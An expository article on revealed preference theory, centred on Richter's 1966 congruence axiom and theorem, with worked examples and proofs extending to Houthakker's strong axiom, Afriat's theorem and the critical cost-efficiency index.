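# Richter's 1966 revealed preference theorem and the congruence axiom

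## Choice data and what it means for a preference to explain them

In economics, revealed preference theory studies what choices show about preferences and when a record of choices could have come from a consistent ranking of the options. Marcel K. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, gave a single condition on such a record, the congruence axiom, and proved that a record meets it exactly when some complete and transitive ranking explains every choice in it. Richter (1932–2014) was a professor at the University of Minnesota who, according to his Star Tribune obituary, *Marcel Kessel Richter*, brought mathematical logic and set theory to questions about preference and rationality.

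### From shopping baskets to arbitrary menus

Revealed preference theory began as a theory of what consumers buy. Economists in the 1870s explained purchases by the pleasure that buyers expected from them. By the 1930s theorists had reduced this to an ordering of better and worse, but the ordering was still a mental state. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to do without it. The historian of economics D. Wade Hands writes in *The Road to Rationalization* that the original aim was to move consumer theory away from mental states altogether and start from behaviour that economists can observe.

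Samuelson inferred preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when a second would have cost no more, the shopper could have bought the second instead, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson then added a consistency postulate, quoted by Border (2012) in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, that someone who selects batch one over batch two "does not at the same time select two over one".

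Suppose apples and loaves cost $1 each, and a shopper spends $6 on four apples and two loaves. One apple and five loaves would also have cost $6, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. Loaves then rise to $2, and the shopper spends $11 on one apple and five loaves, although the first basket would have cost only $8. The shopper has now passed over each basket in favour of the other, which the postulate forbids. If apples had risen to $2 instead, the second basket would have cost $7 and the first $10. The shopper spending $7 could not have bought the first basket, so the two purchases would not have violated the postulate.

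Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, report that Samuelson used this modest postulate to derive almost every restriction that the older utility theory had placed on demand. The remaining restriction concerned "integrability", the question of whether the local trade-offs implied by a shopper's demand fit together into one overall ranking. Economists had treated this as a calculus problem.

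The basic inference does not depend on prices, however. It requires only the set of options the chooser had and which of them the chooser took. Hirofumi Uzawa and Kenneth Arrow had already put the theory in those terms in the 1950s, with abstract options in place of baskets. Richter also dropped any restriction on which sets of options the observer sees. The options may be baskets, candidates or holiday destinations, and there may be finitely or infinitely many of them. In *Rationality and Equilibrium*, a volume in Richter's honour, Aliprantis, Matzkin and colleagues contrast the simplicity of this method with the complicated literature on integrability that preceded it.

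### Menus, choice functions and rankings

A *menu* is a set of options from which we observe someone choose. (Richter called it a "budget", a term from consumer theory.) If a café offers tea, coffee and juice on Monday and only tea and juice on Tuesday, the record has two menus, {tea, coffee, juice} and {tea, juice}. It does not include the menu {tea, coffee}, and the theory does not require it to.

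A *choice function* c assigns to each observed menu the non-empty set of all the options that the chooser finds acceptable. For example, c({tea, coffee, juice}) = {tea, coffee} for a customer who is equally happy with tea or coffee but won't have juice when either is available. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference*, Wakker (1989) interprets this to mean that the chooser, if pressed to name a single best option, would be willing to take any member of the chosen set.

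A *complete preference* is a ranking that compares every pair of options, allows ties, and is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. "Tea and coffee tie, and both beat juice" is a complete preference over the three drinks. Border imagines being offered a holiday in Cork or one in Ayr and having no feeling that relates the two. Completeness rules out this lack of comparison, which is different from feeling that the two are equally good. Transitivity also applies to ties, where it is more doubtful than it looks. A coffee drinker may be indifferent between any amount of sugar and one microgram more. Transitivity would then require indifference between one microgram and ten million, but the drinker may care a great deal about that difference.

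A preference *rationalizes* a choice function if the chosen set in every menu is exactly the set of best options, meaning those at least as good as everything else on the menu. The ranking of drinks just given rationalizes the customer's choice on Monday, and it rationalizes Tuesday's too if c({tea, juice}) = {tea}. A preference can rationalize choices that most people would call mad. In Border's example, a person with a terror of odd numbers prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1, and that preference rationalizes the person's choices.

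We say that x is *directly revealed preferred* to y if the chooser accepted x from some menu that contained y. Given Monday's choices, tea is directly revealed preferred to juice and coffee. Coffee is also directly revealed preferred to tea, because the customer accepted both tea and coffee. The relation is weak, in that it means "at least as good as".

Suppose a complete, transitive preference rationalizes the choice function. If the chooser accepts x from a menu and rejects y, then x is strictly better than y, not just at least as good. Because x was chosen, it is at least as good as everything on the menu. If y were as good as x, transitivity would make y at least as good as everything on the menu too, so y would also be in the chosen set.

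A ranking explains an observed choice only if it places each accepted option at least as high as everything on the menu and strictly above everything rejected. To explain all the observed choices, one ranking must meet both conditions on every menu. Wakker shows that any transitive ranking that does so rationalizes the choice function. The accepted options are best on each menu, and no rejected option is best because an accepted one ranks above it.

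All of this depends on seeing the whole chosen set, which real records seldom contain. A shopper may buy only one screwdriver even when several would do equally well. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, points out that a buyer who does not care whether the handle is red or blue may take red one day and blue the next, and that it would be harsh to call such a buyer irrational. Under a weaker standard, a preference *weakly rationalizes* the data if the observed choices are among the best options, even if some unchosen options are equally good. On its own, this standard rules out no data of this kind. As both Dean and Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, observe, indifference between all options fits any observed choices, because every option is then among the best.

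A laboratory can do better by asking people to strike out the options they would not choose and treating what is left as the chosen set, as Border suggests. Pooling repeated choices is riskier, because a diner who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday may find all three acceptable every day, or may have wanted exactly that sequence. Richter's theorem takes the choice function as given, so anyone who applies it has to justify the step from observed picks to chosen sets separately.

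### The weak axiom and a cycle that passes it

Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which extends Samuelson's postulate to menus, a chooser who accepted x when y was available never accepts y from a menu where x is available and rejected. Border counts four ways to read Samuelson's wording when choosers may accept several options, and this is the usual one. A stricter reading would forbid x and y from each being directly revealed preferred to the other, so every tie would violate the axiom. The readings agree when the chooser accepts exactly one option from each menu.

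Here is a violation, with two menus:

- c({x, y, z}) = {x}
- c({x, y}) = {y}

The first choice requires x to be at least as good as y, but the second requires y to be strictly better than x, so no ranking can explain both. Giving up transitivity would not help, because any relation under which x is at least as good as everything in {x, y, z} also makes x a best option in the smaller menu, where the chooser rejected it. Removing z, which the chooser had not picked, reversed the choice between x and y.

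Any choice function that a complete preference rationalizes must satisfy the weak axiom, then. The converse fails, and three menus of two options each are enough to show it:

- c({x, y}) = {x}
- c({y, z}) = {y}
- c({x, z}) = {z}

Choices can violate the weak axiom only if two menus contain the same two options and the choices from those menus conflict. Here each pair of options appears together in only one menu, so the axiom holds. Yet a complete preference that rationalized these choices would have to rank x strictly above y and y strictly above z. By transitivity it would also rank x strictly above z, but the third choice requires z to be strictly above x. Border uses the same example to distinguish two notions of explanation. A cyclic relation explains the choices in the sense that it picks out the chosen option from each pair, but no ranking can explain them.

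Such a circle can arise even when each comparison is sensible. Bossert and Suzumura retell a story by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa about a Mr. Jones, who is choosing among three properties. He might compare any two of them by asking which is better on more of three counts: cost, space and location. Suppose the properties rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on cost; B, C, A on space; and C, A, B on location. Then A beats B on cost and location, B beats C on cost and space, and C beats A on space and location. In Raiffa's story, a realtor leads Jones around the circle repeatedly, charging a small premium for each swap.

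### Arrow's result and the missing menu

If the realtor offered Jones all three properties at once, this would correspond to adding the menu {x, y, z} to the abstract cycle. The chosen set cannot be empty, so the chooser accepts at least one of the three.

One further observation, the choice from {x, y, z}, exposes the cycle whatever the chooser accepts. If the chooser accepts x, then x was acceptable with z available, yet the chooser took z and rejected x from {x, z}. Accepting y conflicts in the same way with the choice of x from {x, y}, and accepting z conflicts with the choice of y from {y, z}. Accepting two or all three of the options produces more violations.

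Arrow proved in 1959 that if the record includes every finite menu, the weak axiom holds if and only if some complete preference rationalizes the choice function. Amartya Sen later noted that it is enough for the record to include all the two-option and three-option menus. The proof is short and shows why these small menus matter.

We call x at least as good as y if the chooser accepts x from {x, y}. This compares every pair, because the chooser accepts something from every pair. For transitivity, suppose the chooser accepts x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. Wakker uses what he calls a domino argument to show that the chooser then accepts x from {x, y, z}. If the chooser accepts z from the triple, the weak axiom implies that they also accept y, since they accepted y when z was available. If they accept y, they likewise accept x. So they accept x from the triple in every case. By the weak axiom,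 they then cannot choose z alone from {x, z}, so they accept x there too, and x is at least as good as z.

We must still check that this ranking explains choices from menus of every size. If the chooser accepts x from a menu containing y, the weak axiom forbids rejecting x in favour of y from {x, y}, so x ranks at least as high as y. Conversely, suppose x ranks at least as high as everything on a menu from which the chooser accepts y. The chooser accepts x from {x, y}, so the axiom forbids accepting y and rejecting x from the larger menu. The chooser therefore accepts exactly the best options on each menu.

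The pairs supply the ranking, and the triples make it transitive. This requires many observations, since ten options have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a hundred options have 166,650 pairs and triples together. *On the Necessity of Pairs and Triplets for the Equivalence between Rationality Axioms* (He, 2012) gives other conditions on the collection of menus under which many of the standard consistency requirements become equivalent, so this particular list is not essential. Some condition on the menus is still needed, as the three-pair cycle shows.

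Whether that is a defect depends on what the theory is for. Arrow thought that the weak axiom gets its intuitive appeal from choices between two things, and that demand theory would be much simpler if it admitted all finite menus. Sen went further, arguing that if we use the weak axiom to interpret choices, we have no reason to impose it only on shopping budgets. This seems right for someone designing a voting procedure, who can ask how the procedure would behave on any menu. It is little help to someone testing a record of actual choices. Border remarks that theorems about such rich collections of menus are useless for testing, because market data consist of finitely many budgets and contain no pairs or triples. A tester who assumes that the weak axiom would have held on menus nobody offered is assuming part of what the test was supposed to find out.

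The tester should not need the missing menu. The three choices in the cycle already rule out every complete preference, and observing {x, y, z} would only let the weak axiom detect this. The same is true of longer cycles, such as w over x, x over y, y over z and z over w, in a record with just those four pairs. A better condition would find cycles of any length in the data, whatever menus the observer happens to have. It would also have to allow ties, since two options that the chooser accepts together are each directly revealed preferred to the other.

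## The congruence axiom and the proof of Richter's theorem

The weak axiom does not rule out the three-pair cycle because it compares only two menus at a time. Richter's congruence axiom applies to chains of choices across any number of observed menus.

### Chains of revealed preference

Write x V y when x is directly revealed preferred to y, that is, when the chooser accepted x from some menu containing y. (The notation is Richter's, and Border suggests reading the letter as "reVealed".) We say that x is *indirectly revealed preferred* to y, and write x W y, if x V y or if a finite chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y:

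x V u₁, u₁ V u₂, …, uₙ V y.

The links may come from different menus, and x and y need not appear together on any menu. If a customer chooses tea over juice on Monday and juice over water on Tuesday, then tea is indirectly revealed preferred to water, even if the café never offered just those two.

The *congruence axiom* is the following condition. If the chooser accepts y from a menu that also contains x, and x is indirectly revealed preferred to y, then the chooser accepts x from that menu too. In symbols, for every observed menu B and all x and y in B:

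if y ∈ c(B) and x W y, then x ∈ c(B).

Judging by the other choices, x is at least as good as y, so if y is good enough to choose from B, x must be too.

In the three-pair cycle, the chooser takes x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. This gives x V y and y V z, so x W z. The chooser then takes z from {x, z} and rejects x. This violates the axiom, which requires the chooser to accept x there too. Longer cycles violate it in the same way. The axiom allows ties. If the chooser accepts both x and y from some menu, the axiom requires only that the chooser never accept one and reject the other.

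### The theorem and its easier half

By Richter's theorem, a choice function that accepts at least one option from every menu satisfies the congruence axiom if and only if some complete preference rationalizes it. The theorem holds for any non-empty set of options and any non-empty collection of non-empty menus drawn from it.

First, let ≽ be any complete preference that rationalizes the choices, where x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". If x V y, the chooser accepted x from a menu containing y, so x was a best option there and x ≽ y. A chain of V relations from x to y therefore gives x ≽ u₁ ≽ … ≽ y, and x ≽ y follows by transitivity.

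Now suppose that x W y and that the chooser accepts y from a menu B that also contains x. Since y is a best option in B, it is at least as good as everything there. We have just seen that x ≽ y, so by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything in B. The chosen set contains all the best options, so the chooser accepts x, as the congruence axiom requires.

### Building a ranking from the choices

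For the other half, suppose the choices satisfy the congruence axiom. We have to construct a preference that rationalizes them.

The proof starts from the relation W, which is transitive because joining two chains end to end makes a longer chain. We also count every option as at least as good as itself, which matters only for options the chooser never accepted. W is then a partial ranking, because it leaves two options unranked whenever no chain runs between them in either direction.

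Say that x is strictly above y in W if x W y but not y W x. The extension theorem, which the next subsection proves, supplies a complete preference ≽ with two properties:

- if x W y, then x ≽ y;
- if x is strictly above y in W, then x is strictly better than y under ≽.

Without the second property the result would be useless, since indifference between all options has the first.

We check that the best options in each menu B are exactly the chosen ones. If the chooser accepts x from B, then x V z for every z in B. It follows that x ≽ z for every z in B, so x is a best option.

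Conversely, let y be a best option in B. Chosen sets are assumed to be non-empty, so the chooser accepts some x from B. Since y was available, x W y. If x were strictly above y in W, then x would be strictly better than y under ≽, because ≽ keeps every strict comparison. This is impossible because y is a best option, so y W x. Since the chooser accepts x from B and y is also in B, the congruence axiom implies that the chooser accepts y, which completes the proof. Nishimura and colleagues use the same argument to prove a version in which the preference must also respect a given ordering, such as "more of every good is better".

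The theorem fails if chosen sets may be empty. If someone faces only the menu {x, y} and chooses neither, the congruence axiom holds trivially, because it applies only where something is chosen. But every complete preference ranks at least one of x and y as best, so none can rationalize choosing neither.

### Szpilrajn's extension theorem

The result that an incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one is older than revealed preference theory. Szpilrajn (1930) proved it for rankings without ties in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*. Border gives a proof that allows ties and notes that the argument is the same.

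The proof completes a transitive ranking one unranked pair at a time. Suppose the ranking leaves x and y unranked, and we place x above y. To keep the ranking transitive, we must also place z above w whenever z is at least as good as x and y is at least as good as w.

None of these additions can overturn a strict comparison. Suppose v was strictly better than u and we add that u is at least as good as v. We add this only if u was already at least as good as x, and y at least as good as v. The old ranking then placed y at least as high as v, v above u, and u at least as high as x, so by transitivity it placed y at least as high as x. But x and y were unranked, so this is impossible.

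With finitely many options, we repeat the step until no gaps remain. With infinitely many, the process might never end. The general proof therefore considers all the transitive rankings that extend the original and keep its strict comparisons. The union of any nested family of these rankings, where one of any two contains the other, is also a ranking of this kind. Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, then yields a ranking that we cannot enlarge. That ranking must be complete, because otherwise we could enlarge it by filling another gap.

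The axiom of choice lets mathematicians select one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for the selection. The entry *linear extension of a partial order* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, derives Szpilrajn's theorem from a weaker assumption called the ultrafilter principle, but arbitrary infinite sets still require some assumption of this sort. The proof therefore shows that a ranking exists without showing how to write it down.

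This does not matter for real records, which have finitely many menus. Options the chooser accepts together from one menu are tied, so there are at most as many levels to sort as there are menus. Options the chooser never accepts can all go at the bottom. This works even if the menus contain infinitely many options.

Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, give a proof of the extension theorem checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. Their version is slightly stronger because the complete ranking adds no ties between previously unranked options. So if a choice function can be rationalized by a complete preference, some complete preference rationalizes it with no ties except those the choices reveal.

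### A test for finite data

Wakker restates the congruence axiom as a property of a diagram. The diagram has a point for each option and an arrow from x to y whenever the chooser accepted x from a menu containing y. An arrow is *reversible* if the chooser also accepted y from that same menu, and irreversible if the chooser rejected y. The congruence axiom holds exactly when every arrow in every directed cycle is reversible.

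Suppose an irreversible arrow from x to y lies on a cycle. The rest of the cycle leads back from y to x, so y W x. But the chooser accepted x and rejected y from the same menu, which violates the axiom. Conversely, every violation puts an irreversible arrow on a cycle. The weak axiom rules out only such cycles with two arrows.

Here is a record of a café customer's choices, with ties:

- from {tea, coffee, juice}, tea and coffee;
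- from {juice, water}, juice;
- from {water, milk}, water and milk;
- from {coffee, milk}, coffee.

We can test the record without listing every cycle in the diagram, of which there may be many. We group the options into clusters, putting two options together if arrows lead from each to the other, perhaps through further options. The record fails the test if any rejection occurs inside a cluster. Here the clusters are {tea, coffee}, {juice} and {water, milk}, and no rejection occurs inside any of them, so the record passes. The clusters also give the ranking, with tea and coffee tied at the top, juice next, and water and milk tied at the bottom.

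Suppose instead that the customer had accepted both coffee and milk from the last menu. Arrows would then lead from coffee to juice, juice to water, water to milk, and milk back to coffee. The last two are reversible, but the first two represent rejections, so no complete preference fits the choices. The choices still satisfy the weak axiom, because no two menus share more than one option.

The philosopher Bengt Hansson published an equivalent condition in 1968, which uses circles of menus instead of circles of options. It applies to any circle of menus in which each menu contains at least one option that the chooser accepts from the next. Of the options that any two neighbouring menus share, the chooser must accept the same ones from both. In the three-pair cycle, {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z} form such a circle. The first two share only y, which the chooser accepts from {y, z} but rejects from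 {x, y}, so the condition fails.

Wakker derives the equivalence from Richter's theorem. If a complete preference rationalizes the choices, the best options in each menu of the circle are at least as good as the best in the next. Because the menus form a circle, the best options in all of them must be equally good, so an option that belongs to two neighbouring menus and is best in one is also best in the other. For the converse, the menus that produce any cycle of arrows form a circle of Hansson's kind, and the condition implies that every arrow in the cycle can be reversed.

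### Weaker conditions with similar names

Sen's *weak congruence axiom* replaces W with V in Richter's condition: if y ∈ c(B), x is in B and x V y, then x ∈ c(B). As Border notes, this is another form of the weak axiom, so the three-pair cycle satisfies it. Sen called Richter's own condition the strong congruence axiom.

In 1971 Richter introduced the *V-axiom*, which requires the chooser to accept x from B whenever x V y for every y in B, including x itself. He showed that the axiom holds exactly when some relation, which need not be transitive or complete, rationalizes the choices. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura call it D-congruence, with D for "direct", in *Rationalizability of Choice Functions on General Domains Without Full Transitivity* (2004).

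Replacing V with W in the V-axiom gives a condition equivalent to the congruence axiom, provided chosen sets are non-empty. Suppose x W y for every y in B. The chooser accepts at least one option in B, and by congruence must then accept x. Conversely, if the chooser accepts y from B and x W y, a chain leads from x through y to everything in B, so the modified V-axiom requires the chooser to accept x.

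The V-axiom is weaker even than the weak axiom, as an example in Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, shows. A traveller makes these choices:

- from {Amsterdam, Brussels}, Amsterdam;
- from {Brussels, Korea}, both;
- from {Amsterdam, Korea}, both;
- from all three, Amsterdam and Korea.

The relation V rationalizes these choices, so the V-axiom holds. But the traveller accepts Brussels when Korea is available, yet takes Korea and rejects Brussels from the full menu, which violates the weak axiom. The choices also violate the congruence axiom, because Brussels is directly revealed preferred to Korea and Korea to Amsterdam, but the traveller rejects Brussels in favour of Amsterdam.

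This traveller may not be confused. Perhaps they prefer Amsterdam to Brussels but cannot compare either city with Korea, much as Border could not compare Cork with Ayr. Their preference would then be transitive but incomplete. They would make exactly these choices if they rejected an option only when they preferred something else on the menu.

The proof that a rationalizing preference implies congruence used transitivity but not completeness, so if any transitive relation rationalizes a choice function, a complete and transitive one does too. Assuming completeness therefore rules out no further choice functions when "rationalizes" means that the accepted options are at least as good as everything else on the menu. But Bossert and colleagues prove that if choosers may instead accept any option that nothing else beats, transitive preferences with gaps can explain more choice functions than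 complete ones can. So a violation of the congruence axiom may come from a gap in someone's preferences rather than a contradiction in them.

### How much the choices leave open

When the congruence axiom holds, Richter's theorem guarantees that at least one complete preference fits the choices. Usually many do. Suppose someone takes only a from {a, b} and only c from {c, d}, where c is now an option and not the choice function. The preference must place a above b and c above d, and no chain connects one pair to the other. Thirteen complete preferences fit, with ">" for strictly better and "=" for a tie:

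| Ties | Preferences that fit |
|---|---|
| None | a > b > c > d; a > c > b > d; a > c > d > b; c > a > b > d; c > a > d > b; c > d > a > b |
| One | a = c > b > d; a = c > d > b; a > c > b = d; c > a > b = d; a > b = c > d; c > a = d > b |
| Two | a = c > b = d |

Five of these preferences rank a above c, five rank c above a and three rank them equally, so we can't predict from the earlier choices what the person will accept from {a, c}. From {a, b, c, d}, however, the person will accept a, c or both, because none of the thirteen preferences has b or d at the top.

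Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, explain that W contains everything the choices imply about unobserved comparisons. This is because, if no chain connects x and y, the one-gap step in the extension theorem lets us place either one above the other and then complete the ranking, so the data don't determine which is better. Lahiri (1999), in *Zorns Lemma in Rational Choice Theory*, cites Dushnik and Miller's corresponding 1941 result that an ordering without ties consists of exactly the comparisons that all its complete extensions share.

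To predict more, we need further assumptions about the preference. In an example from Caradonna and Chambers, someone prefers an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana tomorrow. The two choices are unconnected, like those above, so thirteen complete preferences over the four dated fruits fit them.

Now assume that the person's preferences are *stationary*, meaning that delaying two rewards by the same number of days never changes which is better. Suppose a banana tomorrow were at least as good as an apple tomorrow. By stationarity, a banana in two days would be at least as good as an apple in two days. With the two observed choices, this gives a cycle: an apple tomorrow is better than a banana in two days, which is at least as good as an apple in two days, which is better than a banana tomorrow, which is at least as good as an apple tomorrow. An apple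 tomorrow would then be better than itself, which is impossible, so the apple must be better than the banana on each day.

This leaves the nine preferences that place both apples above both bananas. Stationarity also implies that the person prefers an apple today to a banana today, although neither was on any menu. Without stationarity, someone could make both observed choices and still choose a banana today over an apple today.

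## Houthakker's strong axiom, Afriat's theorem and the step to a utility function

Houthakker's *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function* (1950) extended Samuelson's postulate from pairs of purchases to chains. In Houthakker's model, a consumer buys exactly one bundle of goods at each combination of prices and income. Under the *strong axiom of revealed preference*, a chain of revealed preferences between distinct bundles never forms a cycle.

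Suppose a shopper has $2 a day for a drink:

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | one tea |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | one coffee |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | one juice |

On Monday the shopper bought tea when coffee was affordable but juice was not, which reveals a preference for tea over coffee. Tuesday's purchase reveals a preference for coffee over juice, and Wednesday's for juice over tea. No two purchases conflict directly, so the weak axiom holds, but the three together violate the strong axiom.

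Such an example needs at least three goods. Rose proved in 1958 that with two goods the weak axiom implies the strong one. *Transitivity of preferences* points out that transitivity then adds nothing testable. The same work draws a parallel with the calculus of demand. The Slutsky matrix measures how purchases respond to small price changes when income adjusts to compensate. In a symmetric matrix, the price of tea affects purchases of coffee exactly as the price of coffee affects purchases of tea. Symmetry lets local trade-offs fit together into one ranking, and it always holds with two goods.

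### From Houthakker's proof to Richter's

Houthakker's proof still belonged to this calculus tradition. It assumed that the consumer's purchases are known at every price and income and vary smoothly with both. Houthakker changed the prices in small steps, adjusting income so that each new bundle was revealed preferred to the last. In a second sequence, he adjusted income so that each new bundle was revealed worse than the last. As the steps shrink, the two sequences converge to a bundle as good as the starting one, and repeating this traces out a surface of equally good bundles. The strong axiom ensures that different paths of price changes give the same surface.

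Richter's proof needs no prices, smoothness or limits, because it links choices into chains to form a partial ranking and then extends that ranking to a complete one. It also covers Houthakker's consumers, because the congruence axiom and the strong axiom are equivalent when the consumer chooses exactly one option from each set.

Suppose the choices violate congruence. Then the chooser takes y from a menu containing x and rejects x, even though x is indirectly revealed preferred to y. The chain from x to y, together with the choice of y over x, forms a cycle. After we delete any steps from an option to itself, the cycle links distinct options and violates the strong axiom. Conversely, suppose there is a cycle of distinct options in which the chooser takes x over y. The rest of the cycle leads from y back to x, so congruence requires the chooser to take y as well. The chooser took only x,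 so the choices violate congruence.

The two conditions differ when there are ties. If someone accepts both tea and coffee from the same menu, each is revealed preferred to the other, so a ban on all cycles between distinct options would rule this out. A ban that counted only choices where the chooser rejected something would be too weak, because the café customer who accepted both coffee and milk would pass, although no complete preference fits those choices. Congruence allows ties but rules out that customer's choices.

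Daniel McFadden, in the volume edited by Aliprantis and colleagues, distinguishes the strong axiom from congruence by what we observe. The strong axiom assumes that choosers have a single best option and that we see it, while congruence allows several best options but assumes that choosers reveal all of them.

### Rankings without a utility function

A *utility function* u assigns a real number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Only the order of the numbers matters. If 1, 2 and 3 represent someone's ranking of three drinks, so do 1, 10 and 1,000.

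Richter's theorem gives a ranking, but some complete preferences have no utility function. The standard example is the *lexicographic* preference, which ranks bundles by the quantity of the first good and uses the second only to break ties. A utility function would have to give each quantity of the first good its own interval of numbers, and these intervals could not overlap. There are uncountably many quantities, but the real line contains only countably many such intervals. Even so, a preference that does have a utility function can lead to the same choices. As Border notes, a shopper with the lexicographic preference spends everything on the first good, and so does a shopper whose utility is the quantity of the first good.

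In 1971 Richter published an example in which no utility function generates the choices themselves. A shopper prefers the heavier of two baskets of apples and pears and, when they weigh the same, the one with the greater weight of pears. The shopper therefore spends everything on the cheaper fruit, and buys only pears when the prices are equal.

Suppose a utility function rationalized these purchases, and give the shopper $1. When $1 buys q kilos of either fruit, the shopper takes q kilos of pears and rejects q kilos of apples. When $1 buys q kilos of apples but only a smaller amount, r kilos, of pears, the shopper takes the apples. So

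u(q kilos of pears) > u(q kilos of apples) > u(r kilos of pears) > u(r kilos of apples).

For every weight q, there is then a gap between the utilities of q kilos of apples and q kilos of pears, and the gaps for different weights never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so every positive real number q would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in a list but, as Cantor proved, not all the positive real numbers.

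The problem cannot arise with finitely or countably many options. With finitely many, we can number the levels of the ranking from the bottom up. With countably many, we can list the options as x₁, x₂, x₃, … and let u(x) be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which x is strictly better than xₙ. If x is at least as good as y, then x is strictly better than every option that y is strictly better than, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x is strictly better than y, its sum also includes a term for y, so u(x) > u(y).

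Even when the options are uncountable, a finite record gives a ranking with finitely many levels, which we can again number. So we could never tell from finitely many observations that someone has a complete preference but no utility function. For complete demand functions, Richter proved that the strong axiom guarantees a utility function if the set of all bundles the shopper buys is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two bundles in it. The fruit shopper never buys a mixture, so this condition fails.

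### Afriat's theorem

In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967), Afriat started from data an economist might really have, a finite list of prices and the bundle bought at each. Samuelson and Houthakker had instead assumed that we can observe the whole demand function, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019).

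At observation t, the shopper faces prices pᵗ and buys the bundle xᵗ. Another bundle y would cost pᵗ·y at those prices. The bundle xᵗ is at least as good as any y that costs no more, and in Afriat's approach it is strictly better than any y that costs strictly less. The strict comparison assumes that the shopper always has some use for more. The money left over after buying y could then have bought a bundle slightly better than y, and xᵗ is at least as good as that bundle.

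The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one. (Afriat called an equivalent condition cyclical consistency, and Hal Varian introduced the present name.) Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, says that the following are equivalent for any finite set of purchases at positive prices:

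- Some complete preference weakly rationalizes the purchases and is *locally non-satiated*, meaning that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for all observations s and t.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function weakly rationalizes the purchases.

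The inequalities in the third condition are the *Afriat inequalities*. We can read uᵗ as the utility of the bundle bought at observation t and λᵗ as the extra utility from one more dollar at that observation. If another bundle would have cost $3 more at the prices of observation t, its utility can exceed uᵗ by at most 3λᵗ.

To find the numbers when GARP holds, we sort the purchased bundles into levels so that no bundle is revealed preferred to one on a higher level. We set utility to 0 and λ to 1 on the top level. For each lower level, we choose one utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that cap it, then make λ large enough to satisfy those that compare its bundles with bundles on higher levels. A large enough λ exists because each higher bundle cost strictly more than the lower one when the shopper bought the lower one. Otherwise, the lower bundle would have been revealed preferred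 to it. Two bundles on the same level have equal utility, and GARP ensures that neither was strictly cheaper when the shopper bought the other.

The numbers then give a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all observations t, of uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

If y was affordable at observation t, then pᵗ·(y − xᵗ) is zero or negative, so U(y) ≤ uᵗ. The Afriat inequalities imply that U(xᵗ) ≥ uᵗ, so the purchased bundle is at least as good as y.

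For example, suppose a shopper buys four units of one good and one of another, written (4,1), at prices (1,2), and buys (1,4) at prices (2,1). Each purchase cost 6 when the other bundle would have cost 9. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the utility of a bundle (a,b) is then the smaller of a + 2b − 6 and 2a + b − 6.

Afriat's theorem implies that if any locally non-satiated preference fits a finite set of purchases at fixed prices per unit, a concave utility function fits them too. Concavity is a substantial assumption, since it means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Such data therefore cannot show that a shopper dislikes mixtures.

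### Measuring a violation

Now suppose the shopper makes the opposite purchases:

| Prices | Cost of (1,4) | Cost of (4,1) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 9 | 6 | (1,4) |
| (2,1) | 6 | 9 | (4,1) |

Each time, the shopper paid 9 when the other bundle cost 6. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, and GARP fails. The Afriat inequalities have no solution either. They require u² ≤ u¹ − 3λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 3λ². Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

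Real shoppers often violate GARP, so economists want to measure by how much. In 1973 Afriat proposed what is now called the *critical cost-efficiency index*, or CCEI. We pick a number e between 0 and 1 and compare each purchase only with bundles that cost at most e times as much. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains, or the upper limit of such values if there is no largest. Suppose a shopper buys each of two bundles for 9 when the other costs 6. When e = 2/3, each purchase counts as costing 6, the same as the other bundle. Both comparisons are then weak, and GARP allows a cycle of weak comparisons. At any higher e both are strict, so the CCEI is 2/3.

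A CCEI of 2/3 means that some increasing utility function makes each purchase at least as good as anything costing up to two-thirds as much. Dziewulski and colleagues call the CCEI arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality, and researchers now apply it to language models too. The index reflects the worst cycle in the data, not how often cycles occur, so adding a thousand consistent purchases to these two would not raise it above 2/3.

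The inference from leftover money can also be wrong. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, goods come only in whole units. A shopper buys one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3). The other good was $1 cheaper each time, so GARP fails and the CCEI is again 2/3. But a shopper who cares only about the number of items could make both purchases, because $3 buys only one item and the extra dollar is of no use to them. If they could have spent that dollar on some divisible good, even one missing from the data, buying the more expensive item would have been a mistake.

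### What the observer must know

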